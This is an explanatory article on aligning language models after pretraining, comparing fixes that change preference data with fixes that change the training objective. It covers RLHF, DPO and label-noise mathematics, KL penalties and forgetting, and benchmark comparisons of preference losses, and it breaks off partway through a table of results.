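# Fixing alignment problems by changing the training data or by changing the training objective

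## What does it mean to fix a model through its data or through its objective?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, preferences and goals. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, most of that effort comes after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the internet. A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant and teaches it which answers people prefer.

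Post-training can also teach a model the wrong thing. Suppose the people who compared answers tended to pick the longer one, and the finished model now pads everything it writes. Its developers can remove the comparisons in which people chose an answer only because it was longer. This is a data-level intervention, which changes the examples a model trains on but not the loss (the number that training tries to make small). Or they can keep every example and penalise the model for each extra word. This is an objective-level intervention, which changes what the training optimises but not the examples.

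### The training pipeline

The classic recipe dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts. Lambert reports that this step used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people.

The next step is to collect preference pairs. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person labels the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". Comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one. The developers then use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores any answer. For InstructGPT, the pairs covered 33,000 prompts. The reward model is usually the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number.

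People supply choices, however, and the reward model has to supply scores. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer is the logistic function of the difference in scores:

$$P(\text{chosen answer preferred}) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $r$ the score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that $y_w$ is preferred, a difference of 1 in its favour means 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs.

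The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model, which the field now calls the policy, writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for including it. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

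Reinforcement learning of this kind takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, and the same paper proposed a shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO starts from the known fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution.

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high scores. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But one can solve the equation for the score instead:

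$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference of their scores, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

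Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The fraction $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ measures how far that probability has moved from the reference model's. An answer's score is $\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y)$, and the margin is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The loss falls as the margin grows.

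With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 1 (the 73% case) requires the chosen answer's fraction to be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the rejected answer's. Even so, the change per token can be small. If the rejected answer's probability stays the same, a chosen answer of 200 tokens reaches this ratio when each token becomes about 5% more likely.

DPO reduces preference training to a fixed set of preference pairs and a loss, so a researcher can change one while keeping the other fixed. This is much harder when the policy keeps generating new answers for a reward model to score. Much of the evidence comparing data changes with objective changes therefore comes from DPO and related methods.

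Training recipes have become longer since InstructGPT. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained on roughly a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. According to Lambert, several of the newest recipes train separate specialist models, then merge their skills into one model. Each added stage has its own examples and its own objective, and developers can intervene on either.

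### The moves on each side

Three of the five main ways to change the data are filtering, truncating and relabeling. Filtering means dropping examples. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, dropped the preference pairs that were too difficult for the model and left the DPO loss unchanged. Win rates rose by 9 to 16% over ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a judge model compares answers with a baseline's. The method also beat a series of DPO variants that changed the algorithm. Truncating means shortening examples, for instance by training on only the first hundred tokens of each answer. Relabeling can mean swapping the chosen and rejected answers when a second look shows that the first annotator got them backwards, or rewriting a prompt to fit its answer.

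The fourth move is to build the pairs differently. The teams behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took their chosen answers from Qwen 3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and their rejected answers from the version with 0.6 billion. Lambert reports that the two teams arrived at this pairing independently. Lastly, developers can add examples that the original set lacked. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service logs might add a few hundred harmful requests, each with a refusal, so that the model keeps refusing such requests.

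There are four ways to change the objective. One is to change the shape of the loss. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps widening it. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) sets a finite target for the margin instead. *Suan* (2026), a safety-training paper that proposes another loss, describes IPO as a way to reduce overfitting by keeping the margin from growing without bound. Another way is to add a penalty term. The standard one is the KL penalty, and raising its coefficient $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started.

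Developers can also give some pairs more weight than others. DPO already does this partly. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's influence on the update is proportional to $\sigma$ of the rejected answer's score minus the chosen answer's score, so a pair that the model orders wrongly by one point gets a weight of 0.73, and a pair that it orders correctly by one point gets 0.27. When they removed this weight, the model could degenerate. Later methods add other weights. WPO, one of many that Song (2026) surveys in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, gives less weight to pairs whose answers the current model would be unlikely to write. Finally, developers can change the reward itself, for example by subtracting a fraction of a point for every token, as in the padded-answers case.

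The difference between a data fix and an objective fix is which part of the training setup the developer edits. The two can be mathematically equivalent. For example, showing the optimiser a pair twice has the same effect as doubling that pair's weight in the loss.

A reward model blurs the distinction between data and objective because it learns from data and then serves as the objective for the policy. If a developer deletes the comparisons that were decided by length and retrains the reward model, the policy faces a new objective, even though no formula has changed. The sensible rule is to classify a fix by what the developer edited. Editing the comparisons is a data change, while adding a length penalty to the finished score is an objective change. Altering the loss that trains the reward model, for instance by requiring a wider score gap where annotators had strong preferences, is also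 an objective change. The same rule covers reinforcement learning with a checking program. The policy writes its own answers in that setting, so the data that a developer controls are the prompts, and the checker is part of the objective.

### The claim that data come first

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of the data-first view in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, published in the position-paper track of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They call for researchers to shift their attention from algorithms and loss functions to the feedback that models learn from.

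Their own survey of the opposing work lists sixteen papers that follow DPO in training directly on preferences, and new losses are still appearing in 2026. The case for such work is that an objective can be faulty whatever the data, as with DPO's unbounded margin. When every annotator agrees on a pair, the data are as clean as they can be, yet the loss has no finite stopping point. Relabelling cannot help because the label is already correct.

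Yeh and colleagues divide reinforcement learning from human feedback into three parts: the feedback, the reward model and the policy. Researchers who develop algorithms work on the reward model and the policy. Yeh and colleagues argue that these researchers therefore assume the feedback reflects what people truly prefer.

The next premise is that it often does not. To support it, three members of the team's laboratory relabelled 160 comparisons from Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of conversations in which people had marked the more helpful or more harmless of two answers. Half of the 160 came from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. Unlike the original annotators, the three could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". By majority vote, they found the rejected answer better in 25% of the cases and both answers bad in another 25%. Their agreement was moderate,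 with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

In one reversed case, a user planning dates says that board games are a great idea and asks for other ideas. The chosen answer talks about board games again, while the rejected one suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together. In a case where both answers are bad, the user asks whether to rob a neighbour's house late at night, and both answers help with the planning. The original annotators had to prefer one of them.

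The team identified six sources of the problem. Among the comparisons on which their annotators disagreed, 37% involved different thresholds for the same standard, 29% involved different standards, and 28% involved matters of taste, such as what to see in San Diego. Only 2% were due to mislabelling. Where both answers were bad, the main causes were harmful suggestions (39%) and false or irrelevant content (36%), which are faults in the answers rather than mistakes by the person judging them.

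On this view, replacing people with AI judges does not remove the difficulty, because a judge model inherits the gaps and biases of its own training data. Yeh and colleagues also cite a finding that GPT-4, asked repeatedly to choose between two subtly different answers, may pick each about half the time. Another problem is that a dataset records human preferences at one moment, though they shift over the years. A further premise is that the quality of data matters more than its size. Yeh and colleagues cite one experiment in which training on 5% of an instruction dataset, selected for difficulty, produced a better model than training on all of it, and another in which 6,000 selected examples gave better results than more than 50,000.

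The most important premise is that a good algorithm cannot make up for flawed feedback. Yeh and colleagues state it cautiously, writing that well-designed algorithms "may fail" or "could fail" on flawed data, which allows that some would succeed. They also call data work "complementary" to work on algorithms, which they grant is "undoubtedly crucial". On a literal reading, they ask for more attention to data but do not rank the two kinds of work.

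Others do rank the two kinds of fix. Lambert says the choice among DPO-like algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data, and he advises students to change the data before the loss. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a controlled comparison of 20 DPO variants, calls loss functions "the wrong axis" and puts their effect at about one percentage point. Song traces many alignment failures to weak or distorted margins that arise when developers construct the data, and says a more reliable judge often brings larger gains than a modified objective.

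These authors do not all mean the same thing by data. Yeh and colleagues count the reward model as part of the algorithm. Song defines data more broadly and includes the format in which preferences reach the optimiser, as single scores, pairs or groups, as a stage of the data pipeline. DPO and IPO therefore appear in that pipeline, under pairwise formats. A broader definition makes it easier to conclude that data matters more than the objective, because data then gets some of the credit for a better loss. The comparison can be tested only if the definition is fixed, either by training on one set of pairs with several losses or by using one loss on several sets of pairs.

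## When are a data change and an objective change the same thing?

Training on a fixed dataset minimises a weighted sum of losses, one for each example:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $w_i$ is the example's weight, which is normally 1. Dropping an example is the same as setting its weight to 0, and including it twice is the same as setting the weight to 2. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to showing the example on every other pass through the data. A developer can therefore reproduce any fixed set of nonnegative weights by changing how often each example appears.

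Giving an example zero weight produces slightly different individual updates from removing it, because the zero-weight example still takes up a place in its training batch. If the objective also contains a penalty, dropping half the examples from the sum doubles the penalty's relative strength, unless the developer rescales it.

Weights that change during training are harder to reproduce by changing the data. For instance, DPO's weight for a pair shrinks as the pair's margin grows. To imitate that with data alone, a developer would have to keep resampling the pairs as the model learned.

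### Cutting answers short

A language model assigns probability to an answer one token at a time, so the log-probability of the whole answer is a sum over its tokens. The DPO margin is then a difference between two sums:

$$m = \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

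Cutting both answers after token 100 has the same effect as masking, which multiplies every later token's term in the DPO loss by zero. The first hundred terms don't change, because the model reads from left to right and the probability of a token never depends on what follows it. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) applies the ordinary DPO loss to truncated answers, which often trained models about as well as full ones.

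Cutting responses short is equivalent to masking their late tokens in DPO only if the mask removes those tokens from the margin. DPO applies a nonlinear function to the whole sum, so late tokens also affect how much weight the pair gets, and blocking only their gradients would leave that influence in place. The equivalence also fails if the software adds an end-of-answer marker at the cut, since the model would then learn to stop there.

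A standard reward model, however, as Lambert describes it, computes a single score from its internal state at the last real token, so there are no per-token losses to mask. Truncation changes the input, and the model learns to score fragments although it will later have to score whole answers. The matching objective change is to keep the full text and read the score at token 100 during training. Some reward models do predict at every token whether the answer will turn out correct, and for those, truncating the text and masking the loss are again equivalent, apart from any averaging over length.

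### Flipping labels at random

Suppose that a random share $\varepsilon$ of preference pairs have their chosen and rejected answers swapped. A swap turns a margin of $m$ into $-m$. Writing $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss on one pair, the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) \;=\; \ell(m) + \varepsilon m$$

The left-hand side is label smoothing, a standard technique that trains a classifier towards, say, 90% confidence in each label instead of 100%. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) credits its use in DPO to Mitchell, who called the method conservative DPO. The right-hand side follows from the identity $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, so random flips amount to a penalty of $\varepsilon$ times the margin.

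With 10% of labels flipped and a margin of 1, the loss rises from 0.313 to 0.413. The more important effect is on where training stops. The penalty eventually outweighs the gain from a wider margin, and setting the slope to zero gives the best margin:

$$-\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m^* = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

When a tenth of the preference labels are wrong, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln 9$ instead of continuing to fall as the margin grows. The loss is 0.325 at that margin and rises to 0.507 at a margin of 5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of $\ln 9$ means a 90% chance of preference, which equals the share of labels that are still right.

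How label flips change the objective depends on the loss. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) treats DPO, IPO and SLiC as different functions of the same margin, $m$. IPO's function is $(m - \tfrac12)^2$, and flipping 10% of labels moves its best margin from 0.5 to 0.4. SLiC's is $\max(0, 1-m)$, and its best margin stays at 1 for any flip rate below one half.

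All this applies to the expected loss. In a real dataset each pair is either flipped or it isn't, and a model large enough to memorise the pairs can keep increasing the margin in favour of each pair's given label without limit. A developer could match label smoothing exactly by including each pair nine times in its original order and once swapped.

Using a single $\varepsilon$ also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models flips whose probability depends on the example, and Im and Li analyse labels that become more random as the true difference in quality shrinks. For the labels Im and Li describe, a single smoothing rate is too high for clear pairs and too low for close ones.

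Chowdhury and colleagues also derive a loss that undoes the flips on average:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} \;=\; \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\, m$$

At a 10% flip rate, the objective gives the recorded order of a pair a weight of 1.125 and the swapped order a weight of −0.125. Adding copies of the pair in either order cannot reproduce this objective, because a dataset cannot contain a negative number of copies.

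### Training on the original model's own answers

Developers who fine-tune a model on a narrow task usually want it to behave as before on everything else. They can add a KL penalty towards the original model, or they can have the original model answer some general prompts and mix its answers into the training data. Expanding the penalty connects the two:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{SFT loss on sampled answers}}$$

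The first term does not depend on the weights being trained, so it has no effect on the gradient. The second is the ordinary SFT loss on answers that the original model wrote. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) derives this identity, and *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) also relies on it. The gradients are equal on average, but sampled answers give a noisier gradient because they supply only one token at each position, while the full penalty compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary.

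The practical difference between changing the data and changing the objective can be small. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught new facts to three models of three to four billion parameters and measured how far the models' scores fell on five general benchmarks. Scores fell by 3.1 points on average when the models trained on their own saved answers as plain text, and by 2.4 points when they trained to match the original model's full probabilities on the same answers.

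The identity applies only to the prompts $x$ that the original model answered. Many developers instead compute the penalty on the fine-tuning examples. The penalty then restrains the predictions that fine-tuning is supposed to change and affects behaviour on other prompts only indirectly.

Shi and colleagues tested this by applying the same penalty, with the same coefficient, to different text. Without the penalty, accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions such as "write in lowercase", fell by 45 points. It fell by 43 points when they applied the penalty to the fine-tuning answers, and by about 3 when they applied it to the models' own answers to 9,600 general prompts. The models learned the new facts about equally well in all three cases.

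Part of that gap may come from the number of tokens constrained, because the fine-tuning answers were short and supplied only about a tenth as many. A better-matched control used the same number of tokens from text the models had generated without a prompt. IFEval scores then fell by 14 points, so it still mattered where the constraint was applied.

Lambert reports experiments that seem to point the other way, in which the KL divergence measured on the new task predicted forgetting of old tasks almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.96$). The two results are compatible if ordinary training changes the whole model at once, so that drift in one place indicates drift everywhere. A penalty can limit drift where it is measured without limiting it elsewhere, so a measure that predicts forgetting well may do little to prevent it when used as a penalty.

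It also matters who wrote the answers. When Marek and colleagues taught a small Llama model a hardware description language, they mixed in another developer's pretraining text. Training on that text with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than using no protection, while a KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated forgetting. The ordinary loss trains the model to imitate whoever wrote the text, so it is equivalent to a penalty for departing from the original model only if the original model wrote the text.

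Shi and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they replaced the models' own answers with the dataset's answers to the same prompts, which raised average forgetting from 3.1 to 7.5 points. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) got its best results by combining a KL penalty with approximate replay, which adds examples that stand in for the model's earlier training data. With a weak penalty, the combination learned the new task as well as standard fine-tuning did, with less than a seventh of the forgetting. This suggests that the penalty and the replay have different effects, since combining two versions of the same term would have helped little.

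### Where the equivalences stop

Reweighting, masking and flipping all work on answers that are already in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the preference pairs compare only A with B. The reference model gives A and B 45% each and C 10%. Take $\beta = 1$ and let the best margin be $\ln 9$, as with 10% flipped labels. Two very different models both reach it:

| Model | A | B | C | DPO margin | KL penalty, as in reinforcement learning |
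|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 81% | 9% | 10% | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| Second | 9% | 1% | 90% | 2.2 | 1.79 |

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the scores of answers A and B, so it is the same for two models that match on that difference, even if the second is more likely to give a third answer, C. If C is harmful, the loss is still the same for both models, however the A–B pairs are weighted. The KL penalty in the reinforcement learning objective does differ between the two models, because it covers every answer a model might give.

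This is the coverage argument, which Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, make precise. A reference model covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

They prove that DPO is guaranteed to approach the best policy only if this holds for every possible policy. Reinforcement learning needs it only for policies within a certain KL distance of the reference model. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own answers, so if C became likely, it would appear in the samples, the reward model would score it, and the KL penalty would grow.

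Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *C2-DPO* that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. At the optimum of that objective, any dataset answer that scores no higher than the best answer outside the dataset falls to at most 37% of its original probability. This includes chosen answers, whose drop in probability is called likelihood displacement.

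In practice, some restraint remains. Asadi and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ still kept a DPO-trained model closer to its reference, presumably because training does little to push it towards answers very different from those in the pairs. Song and colleagues add that displacement can be desirable if both answers in a pair are mediocre and the model generalises to a better one. The loss on the pairs cannot show which of these has happened.

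Song and colleagues' remedy keeps DPO on the existing pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh answers from the model being trained. It beat plain DPO on summarisation and chat benchmarks. It changes the objective, but it also requires new samples, which don't need labels.

These samples must come from the current model because the usual penalty in reinforcement learning is a reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which averages over the current model's answers. Mixing in the original model's answers gives the forward version, which averages over the original's answers. Suppose the current model starts giving a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the original gave it once in a million times. The reverse divergence is about 1.06 and the forward one about 0.11. The forward divergence is smaller because samples from the original model almost never contain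 the harmful answer, so it mostly measures the slight drop in the probability of the other answers.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) treats SFT as minimising a forward divergence from the best policy and reinforcement learning as minimising a reverse one, but these formulas alone don't determine which method forgets less. SFT forgot more in the paper's experiments, even though one might expect the forward version to forget less because it spreads probability over everything in the target. In simulations with simple bell curves, the result depended on the starting model. SFT could forget less when that model had a single peak, while reinforcement learning forgot less when it had several.

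On-policy data also undermines the definition of an objective-level intervention, which is supposed to leave the examples unchanged. If two reinforcement learning runs start from the same model and prompts but use different penalties, they will soon train on different answers.

### Comparing like with like

When a data change and an objective change are equivalent, the choice between them is a matter of convenience. A customer of a fine-tuning service can usually edit the examples but not the loss. An engineer who controls both may prefer to weight examples in the loss rather than delete them, because a weight is easier to adjust.

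Some published comparisons of data changes and objective changes are partly comparisons of something else. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compare ways to stop a model from becoming broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples. They class a KL penalty as a change of training method and added examples as a change of data. But they compute the penalty on the fine-tuning data, and one of their data methods adds the original model's own answers to other prompts. By the identity above, that method is also a KL penalty, applied on those other prompts. A difference in results between these two methods would therefore be better evidence about which prompts to restrain the model on than about whether to change the data or the objective.

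In the remaining cases, the two fixes usually draw on different information. Giving a bad pair zero weight is easy once someone knows it is bad. Label smoothing uses one number for the whole dataset, whereas relabelling needs a judgement on each pair. Chowdhury and colleagues' theory allows a rough comparison. For a simplified class of models and a known flip rate $\varepsilon$, their bound on the error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Making up for 10% flipped labels therefore takes about 1.6 times as many pairs, and making up for 40% takes 25 times as many. However, more comparisons of A with B would still provide no information about C.

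A fair test would give the data change and the objective change the same information, for example by using one judge's verdicts to filter the pairs in one run and to weight them in another. If only the filter uses the judge, the experiment mostly measures how good the judge is.

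## How much does the choice of loss matter once the preference data are fixed?

Papers that propose a new preference loss usually report that it beats DPO, but they use different starting models, data and settings. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences. They trained models with eight losses on the same preference pairs, from the same starting points, and tuned each loss over a similar range of settings.

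The eight losses differ in how they score an answer. DPO and IPO compare the answer's probability with its probability under the reference model. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds, $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the answer's probability adjusted for length.

They also differ in how the two scores enter the loss. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, while a pointwise loss has a separate term for each. ORPO and ASFT show the contrast well because they share a score:

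$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta s_w - \beta s_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}} = -\log\sigma(\beta s_w) - \log\sigma(-\beta s_l)$$

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise. ASFT, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO are pointwise.

### What equal treatment changed

In their original form, ORPO and ASFT combine SFT and preference training in a single stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a separate SFT stage before each, as DPO has. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO in the same setup. A comparison using the original ORPO would have put it almost nine points behind DPO, entirely because of the difference in pipeline.

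The original ORPO and ASFT also lack the parameter $\beta$, which sets how quickly the loss flattens out as the scores improve. Adding $\beta$ and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on a summarisation task by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. On the 8B chat model, the gains were 8.3 and 3.5 points respectively. The largest gap between any two tuned losses in the study was much smaller than 43 points.

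This casts doubt on one result in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, which compared 20 DPO variants without tuning each one. SimPO came last, scoring 38.2% on a set of school maths problems against DPO's 49.8%. That run used a $\beta$ of 0.1. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for maths on larger models from the same Qwen 2.5 family, the best value was 20. SimPO averages over tokens where DPO sums, so its scores lie much closer together and need a much larger multiplier. Much of SimPO's deficit may therefore come from the low $\beta$. Model size matters too, since SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters with the same $\beta$.

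### The results after tuning

For summarisation, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries of 500 posts with reference summaries. For chat, they used UltraFeedback, about 61,000 pairs based on GPT-4's ratings, and tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, a set of difficult user questions. A judge model scores the answers in both tests. All figures are win rates in per cent.

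| Loss | Type | Summaries (3B) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (8B) | ArenaHard (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 35.6 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 23.2 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 23.2 | 15.1 |
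| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 20.8 | 13.5 |

On summaries, seven of the eight losses have win rates within 2.4 points of each other. A win rate near 91% on 500 posts has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the order of those seven means little.

In the 8B chat results, the pairwise losses average 5.1 points higher than the pointwise ones on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 points higher on ArenaHard. The pairwise losses differ from each other by at most 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. A developer who already uses DPO would gain little by switching to IPO or ORPO, but could lose several points by switching to a pointwise loss.

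Gorbatovski and colleagues report p = 0.014 for the split between the four pairwise losses and the other four. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, and this one gave the largest gap, so the p-value is 1 in 70, the lowest this test can produce. The p-value shows that the pairwise losses were the four best, but not how large the gap is.

The replications are more convincing. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise one on both chat benchmarks. On maths problems, where a program rather than a judge model checks the answers, the pairwise losses led by about 1.5 points on average with Qwen 2.5 14B, but the two groups overlapped with the 7B version. The team also tested two further ways of scoring an answer, each in a pairwise and a pointwise loss. The pairwise version won every time, by 2.4 and 0.9 points at 14B and by less than half a point at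 7B.

With Llama 3.2 3B, the chat results were mixed. The pairwise losses led by half a point on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.4 points on ArenaHard, and the groups were level on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions.

Other evidence also suggests that DPO is hard to beat. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, none of the 19 alternatives was significantly better. But the comparison could easily miss a real improvement of a few points, because it used five runs per loss and DPO's own score varied by 2.3 points between runs. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO and still missed the significance threshold, which was stricter than usual to account for the 19 comparisons. The average scores also range from 38.2% to 53.9%, which fits poorly with the paper's estimate that the choice of loss changes the score by about one point.

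On a smaller scale, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found that none of four other losses, including IPO and ORPO, consistently beat DPO for training models to write product reviews in a particular user's style.

The choice of algorithm may also matter only on the task the model trained on. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* trained 1.5B-parameter models on school maths with five methods, including SFT and reinforcement learning. The models' scores differed by up to 19.3 points on similar problems, but by only 0.54 points on harder competition problems and 0.47 on general reasoning tests.

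### Why scoring each answer alone might hurt

Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the gap to what they call prompt-specific bias, meaning that a model's scores are high on average for some prompts and low for others, whichever answer is scored. For example, both answers to an easy question may score highly if both are good.

Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and the model already ranks the answers correctly, with a score of 3 for the chosen answer and 2 for the rejected one. ORPO's loss is $-\log\sigma(1) = 0.31$, and it doesn't change if both scores fall by 2.5, because it depends only on the gap between them. The prompt-only term in the derivation of DPO also cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Lowering both scores by 2.5 reduces ASFT's loss from 2.18 to 0.95, so training with ASFT favors this change even though it doesn't improve the ranking.

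The explanation is that removing the bias takes up some of the model's capacity, leaving less for learning to rank difficult pairs. The model has enough capacity for both when a task is easy, and can do little of either when it is very hard. The gap should therefore appear at intermediate difficulty, which is where Gorbatovski and colleagues place the 8B chat experiment.

In one experiment, tiny neural networks learned to rank 2,000 pairs of numbers. When a constant was added to both numbers for half the prompts, networks with three hidden units ranked better with pairwise losses than with the other losses. With one hidden unit the results overlapped, and with more than four they converged. Without the added constant, all the losses did equally well at every network size.

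The evidence from language models is weaker. The 8B models trained with pairwise losses kept more prompt-specific bias than those trained with pointwise losses, as the explanation predicts, but the 3B models showed no clear pattern. There is also no separate measure of how difficult each task was for each model, so it is easy to call a task "intermediate" after seeing that the losses differ on it.

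### The same loss on different data

An earlier comparison from 2024 across 14 preference datasets found that the quality of the preference data mattered most, followed by the choice of algorithm. It also found that correctly identifying the better of two answers mattered more than the quality of the answers themselves. It compared only DPO and PPO, the reinforcement learning method behind InstructGPT, so its results offer little evidence about the many losses that followed DPO.

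Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran the reverse of the eight-loss experiment in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They kept DPO and all its settings fixed and trained on five public datasets in turn. The table gives the average percentage score over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and instruction following.

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
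| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
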